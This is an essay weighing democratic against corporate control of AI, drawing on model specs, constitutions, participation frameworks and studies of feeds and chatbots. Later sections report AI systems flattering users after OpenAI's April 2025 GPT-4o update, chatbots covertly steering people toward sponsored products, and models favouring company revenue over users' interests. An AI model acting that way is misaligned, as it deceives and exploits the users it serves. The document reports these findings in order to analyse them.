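# Democratic or corporate control of AI: which serves the public better, and who the public is

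## The claim, and who decides how AI systems behave today

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer questions, write software, screen job applicants and choose what people read. A fairly small number of companies decide how the most prominent systems behave. Many people object to this because they think AI should do what society wants, and that the firms that build it should not decide its behavior among themselves. Daly (2026) argues in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* that a person can choose freely among the options on a screen and still have almost no say over who put them there.

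Companies build nearly all notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey of the field, attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6 per cent, to industry. Academic institutions alone produced one, companies and academic institutions together produced five, and other bodies produced two. OpenAI led with 19, ahead of Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. The research group Epoch AI picks the models on this list by hand, for technical advances, historical importance or high citation counts. The figure is therefore a reasonable guide to who builds the models at the front of the field, but it does not measure industry's share of all AI models or of AI use.

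### Three claims in one

"AI should do what society wants, not what companies want" runs together three things that need quite different support.

Part of the claim is that democratic control of AI would give the public better results than company control does. Democratic control means that the members of a defined public hold power over AI's aims and uses as equals and can take that power back. The comparison is about how institutions perform, so the record of companies and governments is evidence for or against it. It could be true for surveillance tools and false for coding assistants.

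There is also a moral claim that the public has a right to decide, whatever the results, so evidence that companies decide well does not refute it. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) describe a case that helps to separate this claim from concerns about results. They imagine that a perfect altruist, who cares about everyone else's welfare as much as their own, sets an AI system's goals. The altruist chooses the goals society would have chosen, so there is nothing to object to in the results. But if the altruist misreads what society wants, or society changes its mind, the altruist becomes a dictator. Korinek and Balwit think this is a significant risk wherever no democratic process can correct the error. Their worry is about that error, whereas someone who holds the moral claim would object even while the altruist was getting everything right, because nobody had given the altruist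 the authority to decide.

AI researchers use the word "alignment" for the task of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Korinek and Balwit reviewed the standard definitions and often could not tell which people were meant. Stuart Russell writes of machines whose objectives match "our own" and Brian Christian of models that capture "our norms and values", but neither makes clear whether "our" refers to all of humanity, some representative group or just the people who control the system. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, proposes asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, rather than whether it is aligned in the abstract. The vagueness is just as common outside the research literature. Daly's short column moves between three publics that could easily want different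 things: teachers who choose classroom tools, residents near a proposed data centre, and everyone affected by a public agency's AI contract.

Neither the comparison nor the moral claim has a definite meaning until someone specifies which public they refer to. Stanford HAI attributes 50 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to the United States and 30 to China. An American law restraining OpenAI might give Americans more democratic control over AI, but for a user in Nairobi it would replace one foreign decision-maker with another.

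### Who decides what

Several decisions together determine how a chatbot answers a question about abortion or a request for help with a weapon. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of an AI system into stages, from whether to build it for a given use, through data, labels, design and training objectives, to fine-tuning, release and adjustments to the running system. According to the paper, a small number of people currently make many of the consequential choices centrally. For large language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, most of what the public notices results from five of these choices: the data, the human ratings, the written rules of conduct, the terms of release and the list of permitted uses.

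A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing. Staff at the company decide which writing to collect and which to filter out. Millions of people wrote it, but, as Bachmann and colleagues point out, a small group usually designs the methods for collecting and selecting it. Outsiders can rarely check these choices, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose even the size of the training data for several of their largest models.

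A model trained only to predict text can continue a passage but won't necessarily help anyone, so companies train it further, often on human ratings. People compare several answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the company then adjusts the first model until its answers score well with the second. The raters have limited power, because the company recruits them, writes their instructions and decides what to do when they disagree. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes such methods as costly and prone to build biases into the scores used to train the model. At this stage, staff also choose much of the system's objective, the measurable goal it is trained towards. The economist Maximilian Kasy bases his case against company control on who makes that choice.

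In 2022 researchers at Anthropic proposed Constitutional AI, in which written principles replace much of the raters' work. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that the company uses it directly in training to generate artificial examples and rank candidate answers. Amanda Askell wrote most of the text, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections. *Claude's Constitution* provides that Anthropic's official decision-making processes "get the final say" when Anthropic, its business customers and its users disagree about safety. It also mentions narrower guidelines, some of which Anthropic may use in training without publishing them widely.

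OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public description of how the company intends its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the text is written. Any employee can comment or propose a change, dozens have written parts of the text, and a broad group from different departments approves the final version. The company also collects public comments and credits them with many changes, but approval stays within the company. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and minimising harm. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one.

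Written rules do not fully determine what a model does. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet match its Model Spec. Training lags behind the text, sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, and cannot cover every situation users will create. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then fail in new situations. If the public wrote the rules instead, it would face the same problems.

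The company's leadership also decides whether to release a model and on what terms. In 2025, the most common route was access through an API, which was used for 45 of the 95 notable models. The model stays on computers the developer controls, and customers send it requests over the internet, so the developer can restrict the model or withdraw it. A developer that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, gives up most of that control, because anyone with enough computing power can run and alter a copy. Some companies have written policies about how dangerous a model may be before they must add safeguards. Anthropic (2023) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary framework, so the company can amend it. Three new versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026.

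Lastly, companies publish rules on how customers may use their models. Anthropic announced a new usage policy on 8 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November. The policy tightens the rules on weapons software, surveillance, election targeting and AI-controlled hardware, according to *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026). Legislatures usually consider most of those subjects theirs to regulate, and few of them could change the rules in five weeks.

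### What law and customers can change

Law can in principle govern all of these decisions. Askell and Carlsmith accept that regulation can influence Anthropic's processes, and OpenAI's hard rules, which no customer can switch off, bar its models from illegal conduct. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission's timeline, as TechInformed reported it in January 2026, set enforcement to begin on 2 August 2026. Lawmakers mainly lack information. They can require disclosure by statute, but somebody has to know what to ask for. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and Stanford HAI warns that this makes it harder for outsiders to audit development or check companies' safety claims.

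Customers have a different kind of influence, because they can adjust a model's behaviour within limits the company sets. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications inside those boundaries, and users direct the model's work inside whatever the developers allow. Much of the Spec consists of defaults, which apply unless a customer asks for something else. A user can generally get the model to insult them, although the default is against abuse, but cannot get help making a bomb. Some of the adjustable defaults are important. By default Claude should be even-handed on political questions, but Askell and Carlsmith write that a business building a product on Claude may wish to change this, and that Claude should generally go along within its other limits. The people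 who use that product have no part in the change.

Customers can also leave, though they have few alternatives. In a mid-2025 survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, cited by TechInformed, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 77 per cent of business use of large language models. Shareholders also have some influence, and the 2026 proposals for public ownership would make the public a shareholder. People who do not buy from a company, own part of it or vote in a country that regulates it have none of these ways to influence it, however much its system affects them.

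### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit define two terms that help describe that last case. A system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, their word for whoever creates, runs and controls it. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. The gap between the two consists of externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on people outside a transaction.

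Korinek and Balwit give the example of Mark, a developer who builds a recommendation system to keep social network users engaged for as long as possible. The system works, but Mark learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation and leaves it unchanged. It has direct alignment because it does exactly what its operator wants, but it lacks social alignment because it harms everyone else and Mark ignores that harm. If the polarisation dismayed Mark, the same system would lack direct alignment too, because he gave it a goal narrower than the one he really had. Engineers could then help him specify his goal better. If he is indifferent, Korinek and Balwit look to outside pressure from law, markets and social norms.

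A socially aligned system can still harm some people. A company whose AI takes customers from a rival does the rival serious harm, but most societies permit this because competition benefits consumers. A system that displaces some workers may still be worth having if it creates enough value. Korinek and Balwit ask that harms and benefits be balanced as society would choose, which again raises the question of which society is meant and who reports its choice.

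Frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general models, already take positions on this. In one worked example from OpenAI's account of the Spec, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer supplies the plan, and an answer that first asks the user to justify the business ethically counts as a violation. Tobacco is one of the clearest cases of a business that harms third parties, so OpenAI has deliberately put the user's wishes ahead of everyone else's here. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". On that view, tobacco law should deal with the harm from tobacco, and a company that trained its models to follow its own idea of the social good would be taking more power from the public. The argument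 is a good one where a law exists and works. It is much weaker for harms that no legislature has yet considered, and a new technology can be expected to produce some of those.

Askell and Carlsmith go further towards social alignment. They distinguish Claude's principals, meaning Anthropic, its business customers and its users, from third parties. Claude should give weight to its principals' instructions and to third parties' interests. A bystander's protection therefore depends on how well Anthropic and Claude judge what is good for the bystander. If they judge well, company control may turn out better than democratic control. Even then, the moral claim would stand, because the bystander would still have no say.

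## What counts as democratic control of AI

Companies, governments and activists offer people in that bystander's position a free chatbot, a survey, a share of the profits or a law, and call each of these democracy. Democratic control is narrower than any of these, because it requires a defined public, power, equality and the ability to take the power back.

Democratic control of AI requires a defined public, because otherwise nobody can tell who may take part. That public must have power, meaning that a different decision by it would produce a different system or a different use of the system. Its members must have an equal say, which allows for elected representatives and expert advisers but rules out votes in proportion to wealth. The public must also keep its authority, because if it gives that up permanently, it no longer has control, even if the vote to do so was fair.

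Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, borrow a definition of democratic processes that centres on "a kind of equality among the participants at an essential stage". Equality isn't enough by itself, as a mathematical example from Bachmann and colleagues shows. Suppose an AI system *f* takes a request *X* and the stated preferences *P*₁ to *P*ₙ of *n* people, and returns the answer *f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ). A standard test of equal treatment, called anonymity, is that the answer must not depend on which person holds which preference. A system that ignores everyone's preferences, so that *f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *f*(*X*), passes this test.

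### Use, development, profits and governance

When AI companies talk of democratising AI, they usually don't mean democratic control of it. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) identifies four meanings of the term. Democratising use means getting the tools to more people, as in Microsoft's plan to put AI into every application. Democratising development means letting more people build them. For example, more than 1,000 volunteers spent a year making BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Democratising profits means sharing them more widely. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, a firm would bind itself to donate part of its profits in any year when they exceeded, say, 1 per cent of the world's economic output. Democratising governance means giving more people influence over decisions about AI, including whether to build a system and who may use it.

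Democratic governance of AI can conflict with democratic use and development. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from direct access to an AI tool for discovering drugs, and others could use it to look for new toxins. If the public voted to license the tool to a few laboratories, governance would become more democratic, but use and development would become less so. Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence, because wider access is desirable only if the people it affects would accept it. They suggest calling the other aims "broad accessibility".

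That settles which of the four should be called democratic, but it seems too strong as a claim about value. Access can be worth having without being democratic, since a person with no doctor nearby benefits from good medical advice whether or not an assembly has approved the chatbot that gives it.

### State control and "democratic AI"

Moving power over AI from a company to a government does not automatically give it to the public. Ovadya and colleagues point out that autocrats and politicians may both try to concentrate and entrench their own power. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes three arrangements by who sets the rules. A firm's owners set its rules, while a regulator's rules come from statute. In a commons, a resource that a community manages together, most of the people the rules affect can take part in changing them. The regulator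 and the commons differ less than this suggests, since voters can change a statute through the legislature they elect. State control can therefore be democratic, but only where voters have that influence in practice.

The phrase "democratic AI" has also become a product label. In *Introducing OpenAI for Countries*, OpenAI (2025) defined it as AI that protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles. In the company's examples, people choose how they work with AI, governments are kept from using it to gather power, and companies compete freely. OpenAI said that working closely with the US government was the best way to advance democratic AI. A separate security document lists a coalition to promote OpenAI's "U.S.-built democratic AI" among the programme's aims. *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (Stan, 2026) describes the OpenAI chief's argument as a choice between the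 United States and its allies on one side and authoritarian governments on the other.

OpenAI's definition of "democratic" has some substance, because limits on surveillance and repression help sustain a democracy, but it does not let any public decide what the models do. The programme's first partnership was a data-centre project in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* placed in an initiative "rooted in democratic values". Sherwood News' *OpenAI's plan for democratic AI* noted that the United Arab Emirates is a monarchy with a history of human rights violations, so "democratic" here cannot mean that the people of the partner country are in charge.

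### The Democracy Levels Framework

Ovadya and colleagues offer a framework for measuring how much power has moved from a "unilateral authority" to a democratic process. A unilateral authority is a body, such as a company or government, that can decide matters within some area without anyone else's approval. The framework has six levels, which depend on how many roles the authority has handed over. Their running example is a set of rules on how AI systems may persuade people.

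| Level | Who decides the rules on AI persuasion | What moves a decision up to this level |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The authority writes the rules alone. | Nothing: this is the starting point. |
| L1 | A democratic process recommends rules, and the authority interprets them as it wishes. | The authority asks, on a question and at a time of its own choosing. |
| L2 | The process writes finished rules, which take effect unless the authority amends or vetoes them. | The authority accepts the rules by default and can depart from them only by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance. |
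| L3 | The process writes rules that bind the authority, unless a pre-established procedure finds them infeasible. | The authority gives up its veto. |
| L4 | A binding process starts automatically on a set condition, such as the coming deployment of a new model. | The authority gives up the choice of when to ask. |
| L5 | Democratic bodies that check one another also decide when and how such processes run. | The authority gives up control of the procedure. |

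L1 involves no democratic control in the sense used here. At L2 the public sets the default, but the authority can still decide otherwise. At L3 the public controls one decision, but the authority chose the question and never has to put another one to the public. Lasting control over an area of policy, with the chance to revisit earlier decisions, requires at least L4.

One company can be at several levels at once. Its decisions to release models might be at L2 and its written rules of conduct at L4. It can also make a commitment binding for only two years, or only until a model passes a particular test.

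A process can reach a high level even if the people with the power don't represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues rate the Meta Oversight Board's binding decisions about individual posts at L4 and its broader policy advice at L1. Meta did not design the board to be democratically representative, so even the binding decisions fail the requirement of equality. The framework therefore has a second part for assessing quality, with questions about whether the participants resemble the population and know enough to decide, whether the authority can bind itself legally and technically, and whether the public knows about the process and accepts it.

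Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving to a higher level with a poor process may bind everyone to a bad decision. They leave open which decisions belong at which level, but they see a stronger moral case for handing over power when a decision has externalities, when the people it affects cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost.

### Participation without power

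Most public involvement in AI stays near the bottom of this scale. Sherry Arnstein made a similar complaint about citizen participation in 1969, when she arranged its forms on a ladder. On the lowest rungs, officials educate or manipulate citizens into supporting a decision. The middle rungs are tokenism, where officials consult citizens but give their views little weight. At the top, citizens share the decision or make it themselves. *The urban right to AI* (2026) places user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports in the middle of the ladder when they come without enforceable rights to influence decisions.

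*Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) explains what is wrong with this even when the company listens. A benevolent dictator treats people well but could stop at any time. Political philosophers call such dependence on another's will domination. Participants depend on a developer's goodwill in the same way if the developer decides whom to invite, which suggestions count and whether to hold another meeting. Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that the comparison may seem extreme and apply it to developers in a milder sense. The same objection applies to Korinek and Balwit's altruist, even if the altruist makes no mistakes.

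The introductory recitals of the European Union's AI Act say only that providers should involve stakeholders "when relevant" and that some deployers "could" do so. Maas and Moreno Inglés propose a remedy they call "participation teeth". The law would put an independent party, trained in including stakeholders, into the design process to suggest whom to involve and check what the developers did with the answers. Developers would have to disclose the input they received and how they used it, and participants could contest the result. Genuine control would also require that people can refuse a system altogether, an option they seldom get when developers invite them to take part. This power matters most because, although disclosure makes people harder to ignore, the developer still decides unless the independent party can overrule it.

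Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2022 that the use of AI does not by itself justify public participation, which takes money and time and can lead to worse-informed decisions. He thinks these drawbacks are justified where power is coercive, where its effects are pervasive or where people are bound together in a cooperative system, and that AI creates none of these conditions by itself. For example, an algorithm used in a court is coercive because the court is. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI is now so embedded in medicine, finance and justice that people in modern societies can no longer opt out of it. This is a fair reply about AI as a whole, but it is a much weaker argument for having the public help design any particular product, since people can easily do without many of them.

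There is also evidence that giving participation legal force may not be enough. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) analysed twenty-two documents about three American cases: a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, police surveillance under Detroit's Project Green Light, and Oakland's ordinance on police surveillance technology. In Allegheny, choices about procurement and design came before any community engagement. Detroit ran a fully documented process that produced no change. Pandey and Saxena argue that agencies record participation as attendance counts, coded comments and compliance reports, which have no place for a demand not to deploy the system at all. A law that requires consultation also requires proof of it, so it can produce more of the same records.

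Oakland did better, with one of the strongest such laws in the country, but the ordinance has an exception for "exigent circumstances", which its own organisers immediately identified as a way for institutions to evade it. Pandey and Saxena picked the three cases to illustrate different forms of the problem, so the cases cannot show how common it is. Their most useful example may be the Scandinavian UTOPIA project, an early attempt to give workers a say over workplace technology. A trade union backed the agreement, so the participants had an organisation of their own, independent of the institution they were trying to influence.

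### Five cases

Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, argues for openly released AI models in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026). He imagines a dissident planning a protest overnight. If she asks a chatbot on a company's servers, the company can read her questions and a government can demand them. If she runs a model on her own laptop, her questions stay there, and she doesn't need a credit card from a trusted bank. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that open releases give more people meaningful influence over how AI is developed, evaluated and governed.

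Open release does transfer power, but to individuals with the necessary hardware and skill. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), which examined a Reddit forum for people who run open models, found that users valued working offline, keeping sensitive data on their own machines and avoiding silent updates. It describes the models as tools for autonomy more than for democratisation. Garrido-Merchán distinguishes open access, where no rule limits what anyone takes, from a commons, where a community makes the rules. An open model is normally a case of open access. A public also cannot reverse a release, because, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes, release creates permanent and widely distributed access. Open release is therefore not democratic control. A public could decide democratically to release a model, but it would be giving up control over what people did with it.

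*A consultation the company may ignore* is L1, and it isn't control either. It may still have some influence. Anthropic, for example, trained a deployed model on one principle from a public exercise, but the participants could have done nothing if the company had rejected every principle. In an open call for comments, such as OpenAI's on its Model Spec, the respondents also select themselves, which Seger and colleagues think gives their conclusions only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy.

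A public fund whose shares carry no votes democratises the profits from AI but gives citizens no control over the AI itself. If citizens decide how to spend the dividends, they have democratic control over that money, which could be a very large amount. The fund could sell its shares in protest, but it could not stop a release or change a training objective. It would give citizens democratic control of the AI only if its shares carried votes and the public could direct whoever cast them.

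*An order from an elected executive that no legislature approved.* This is the hardest of the five cases. The public is defined: it is the electorate, whose members voted as equals and can vote the executive out, which they can't do to the head of an AI company. But an executive who needs nobody's approval for the order is a unilateral authority in Ovadya and colleagues' sense, and the decision itself is at L0. Voters chose a candidate for many reasons, perhaps years earlier, and may have to wait years to object.

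Whether an executive's order about AI counts as democratic control depends on where the power to give it came from. If the legislature delegated that power in an earlier statute and can withdraw it, and courts can enforce its limits, the order is an indirect form of democratic control. Modern governments make many decisions this way. If the executive claimed the power for itself, the order is state control, even if most voters like it, because an election authorises someone to use the powers of an office but not to decide how far those powers extend.

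An AI product is not under democratic control just because a billion people use it and may leave. Ovadya and colleagues agree that individuals should ideally make most decisions about their own use of AI, with exceptions for systemic effects, significant externalities, and cases where what people choose in the moment differs from what they would want on reflection. They also note that switching between AI systems is often difficult, particularly when a system is built into a device or service. Even if leaving were effortless, users would decide only whether to accept the product and would have no part in deciding what it will be. Their departures can put pressure on the company, but the company chooses how to respond. Large customers have more influence than small ones, and people who are affected by the product but have never used it can't apply pressure by leaving.

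## The argument that company control departs from the public interest

Kasy (2025), in *The means of prediction and the production function of AI*, argues that companies will steer AI away from the public interest and that markets will not stop them. The argument has five premises:

1. An AI system maximises some measurable objective.
2. People disagree about the right objective, because automated decisions leave some of them better off and others worse off.
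3. Whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy that AI needs chooses the objective.
4. Companies control most of these inputs, and their owners choose objectives that pay.
5. Markets do not correct the choice, because of externalities and market power.

If all five hold, companies will often build AI with objectives that the people it affects would reject. Kasy wants those people to have a say in the objectives, for example through panels chosen by lot.

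### Objectives and the people who choose them

Kasy uses a textbook definition of AI as a system that takes in data and chooses the actions that score highest on some measure. Kasy thinks most controversies over AI come from conflicts over whose interests the system serves. Critics often blame failures in the process instead, such as a social network rewarding quick clicks when it should have rewarded lasting interest, or a court's software misjudging which defendants will reoffend. But some employers use software to filter out job applicants who seem likely to join a union. Making that software more accurate would please the employer and shut out more of those applicants, so engineers can't settle the dispute by fixing an error.

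The definition fits a union filter better than a chatbot. Kasy describes a language model's objective as a weighted mix of next-word prediction and human ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a longer mix for ChatGPT, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's Model Spec, and whether users like them. It would be hard to identify a single corporate aim from that list. But OpenAI chooses the items and their weights, and it acknowledges that these shape the finished model's behavior.

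Companies get to make this choice, on Kasy's account, because a competitive model takes enormous quantities of data and computing power. He cites a formula that researchers at Google DeepMind fitted to the errors of language models in 2022:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *A*/*N*⁰·³⁴ + *B*/*D*⁰·²⁸ + *L*₀

Here *L* is the model's average error in predicting text, *N* is its number of adjustable parameters, and *D* is the amount of training text. *A* and *B* are constants, and *L*₀ is the error that remains however large *N* and *D* become. Doubling *N* shrinks the first term by about 21 per cent, and doubling *D* shrinks the second by about 18 per cent. Doubling both takes roughly four times the computing power, so each further improvement requires much more computing power than the last. OpenAI had raised $57.9 billion by July 2025 and spent much of it on computing. Kasy concludes that universities and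 other non-commercial bodies can no longer compete.

This explains well why so few organisations train the leading models, but it doesn't show that those organisations are free to do what they like with them. Expertise belongs to employees, who can refuse a project or resign, and governments can restrict the use of data and energy.

To support the premise that owners choose what is profitable, Kasy relies mainly on examples, such as feeds that maximise engagement and apps that charge each customer as much as that customer will pay. But companies usually profit by selling people something they want, so the profit motive alone doesn't show that the public loses. The argument depends mostly on the premise about markets.

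### Two designs for one product

Suppose a company can build an assistant in two ways. Design A steers users towards advertisers' products and fills other people's websites with automated reviews. Design B does neither. The table gives everyone's gains and losses in the same units of money.

| | Firm's profit | Users' gain after payment | Effect on outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 10 | 4 | −3 | 11 |
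| Design B | 7 | 6 | 0 | 13 |

The firm picks A because it earns 10 from A and only 7 from B, although B is worth 13 in total and A only 11.

Informed users who can switch may close the gap without a law or a vote. If a rival offers B and both products are free or cost the same, users who understand the difference move to the rival and gain 2. The firm's profit of 10 depended on having those users, so it has to adopt B too and accept a lower profit.

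That result depends on prices not changing. If the firm can cut the price of A by slightly more than 2, its users get more than 6 and stay, and it still earns almost 8. The rival can cut its price too, but it will lose the price war, because A creates 14 for the firm and its users together and B creates only 13. By the end, users could have 13 of the 14, up from 4, and the firm 1. Competition would not have helped the outsiders, who would still lose 3.

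If the loss of 3 falls on the users instead, design A is worth only 1 to them. Even a monopolist would then choose B, because it could raise the price of B by 4, earn 11 instead of 10, and leave users with 2 instead of 1. So markets tend to handle a harm well when the people who pay for the product bear it and know about it, but they have no such tendency when it falls on somebody else.

LaCroix describes this difference by dividing an AI system's principals, a term from economics for those on whose behalf another acts, into two overlapping groups. "Shareholders" are the people directly involved in making, deploying or profiting from the system, including developers, regulators and users, whether or not they own shares. "Stakeholders" are the people it affects. LaCroix expects the most serious misalignment where the two groups are distinct. The price war is an example, because it produces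 the design that is best for the firm and its users combined but harms people who are only stakeholders. Counting regulators as "shareholders" is odd, since their job is often to protect everyone else.

### Why refusing to share data does not help

Data creates an externality that individual consent cannot address. Kasy describes a health insurer that collects medical records to predict who has a certain disease. It uses differential privacy, a technique that adds enough randomness to the results that nobody can tell whether they include a particular person. Sharing a record then has almost no downside for an individual, and a small payment makes it worthwhile. The insurer learns from the records how the disease correlates with publicly available facts about people, then refuses to cover everyone who fits the pattern, including those who never shared any data.

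In the simplest case, the insurer predicts an outcome *Y* from observable features *X* with the formula *Ŷ* = *X* · *β*, where *β* is a set of weights it learns from the records. Once it has *β*, it doesn't need anyone's record. Withholding one record hardly changes *β*, so it doesn't protect the person who withholds it. People who accept the payment have no reason to consider the harm to others, which economists call a data externality. A hundred thousand people can each sensibly accept the payment and together make insurance unobtainable for everyone with the disease, including themselves.

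Kasy accepts that such externalities can also be beneficial. A doctor could use the same *β* to find the disease early. Giving people ownership of their data, which is how he interprets the European Union's data protection law, does not distinguish the doctor's use from the insurer's. A law that stopped insurers from refusing cover because of such predictions would distinguish them, and a legislature could pass it without choosing the objective of any AI system. The example is therefore a stronger argument for public control over how companies use AI than over what they train it to do.

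Kasy's other objection to markets is market power. A social network is more useful when more people are on it, so a user who leaves over its data collection loses contact with friends. Kasy calls these networks "artificial natural monopolies". Their owners could let users reach people on rival services, as telephone companies do, but choose not to. The argument is much weaker for chatbots, since a person can change chatbots without persuading anyone else to move. Chatbot makers' market power comes more from the cost of training, and several large companies do compete for customers.

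### What feeds promote and what users want

Social networks usually rank posts by how likely a user is to like, share, reply to or linger over them. They typically earn their money from advertising, so they profit when people stay longer. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether this kind of ranking gives users what they say they want. In February 2023, for each of 806 American users of Twitter (now X), they collected the first ten posts the company's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the posts in random order, rated each one and said whether they wanted to see more like it.

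The posts Twitter's algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the plain timeline, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Users liked the algorithm's posts very slightly more overall, by 0.06, but liked its political posts less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so for political posts, a ranking that was good for the company matched users' stated preferences less well than the plain timeline did.

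These differences are modest, and the remedy isn't obvious. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the posts by users' stated preferences, anger and partisanship fell, but mainly because users saw fewer posts from the other side. They also cite an experiment of up to three months on Facebook and Instagram, in which the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on hostility between political camps. Their own study is better evidence of a gap between what companies show users and what users say they want than of lasting harm to society.

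Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, also found a gap between users' values and those the algorithm promotes. In autumn 2024, they asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as tradition and caring for others, and compared the answers with the values expressed in their feeds. On a scale from −1 to 1, users' values correlated at 0.302 with those in posts from accounts they chose to follow, but at −0.150 with those the algorithm promoted. The mismatch was much worse for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041).

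Users' behavior may be part of the explanation. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to posts that annoy them, and X's algorithm can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues have not yet tested this mechanism causally. If it is right, the company still decided how much weight to give the misleading signal that users supply.

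### Flattery and advertising in chatbots

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. The company had added a reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI launched it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April.

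This is weaker evidence for Kasy than it first appears. OpenAI followed its users' ratings too closely, and nothing in its account suggests that it set out to profit at their expense. The episode does show that a measurable substitute for users' welfare can mislead a company, and that a company may trust such a measure over its own experts. The quick reversal counts in favour of company control, although users could easily see this fault.

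Advertising can put a company's interests in conflict with its users'. OpenAI introduced ads in February 2026, and users could avoid them by paying for the Plus or Pro plan or by accepting fewer free messages a day, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026). *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes ads below ChatGPT's answers for some users of its Free and Go plans, and ads around or within Google's AI Overviews, the summaries it adds to search results. In the economic model of *Monetizing Intelligence*, some users on plans with full advertising are better off than they would be if only subscriptions were offered, while people who pay to avoid ads are worse off. The company can also have a reason to hold back the quality of the plan with ads, because improving it may reduce what others will pay for the plan without them.

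Advertising is harder to guard against when a chatbot promotes products within the conversation than when an ad sits below an answer and leaves it unchanged. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose a book to keep from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were designated as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent of participants chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2 per cent did. Adding clear "Sponsored" labels and a warning in advance lowered the share to 55.5 per cent, which was not a statistically significant fall. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its purpose, 40.7 per cent chose a sponsored book, and participants' accuracy in identifying the promoted books averaged 9.5 per cent.

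This weakens the hope that informed users will close the gap between designs A and B, since most people who had the information did not act on it. It is less clear whether they lost anything. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the rest, and participants in every group were about equally willing to give up their book for a dollar. The researchers also told the chatbots to persuade, so the results show what a company could do with a chatbot.

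The user's loss is easier to see when a model recommends a product that costs more. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) put models in situations where the company's revenue conflicted with the user's interest, and most of the models favoured the company in many of them. In 83 per cent of cases, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much.

### Owners with opinions

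Some owners want influence as well as money, so the premise that owners choose what is profitable is too narrow. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is the best-documented case. When a user asked it in 2025 to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it named misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his (Here & Now, *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself*, 2025).

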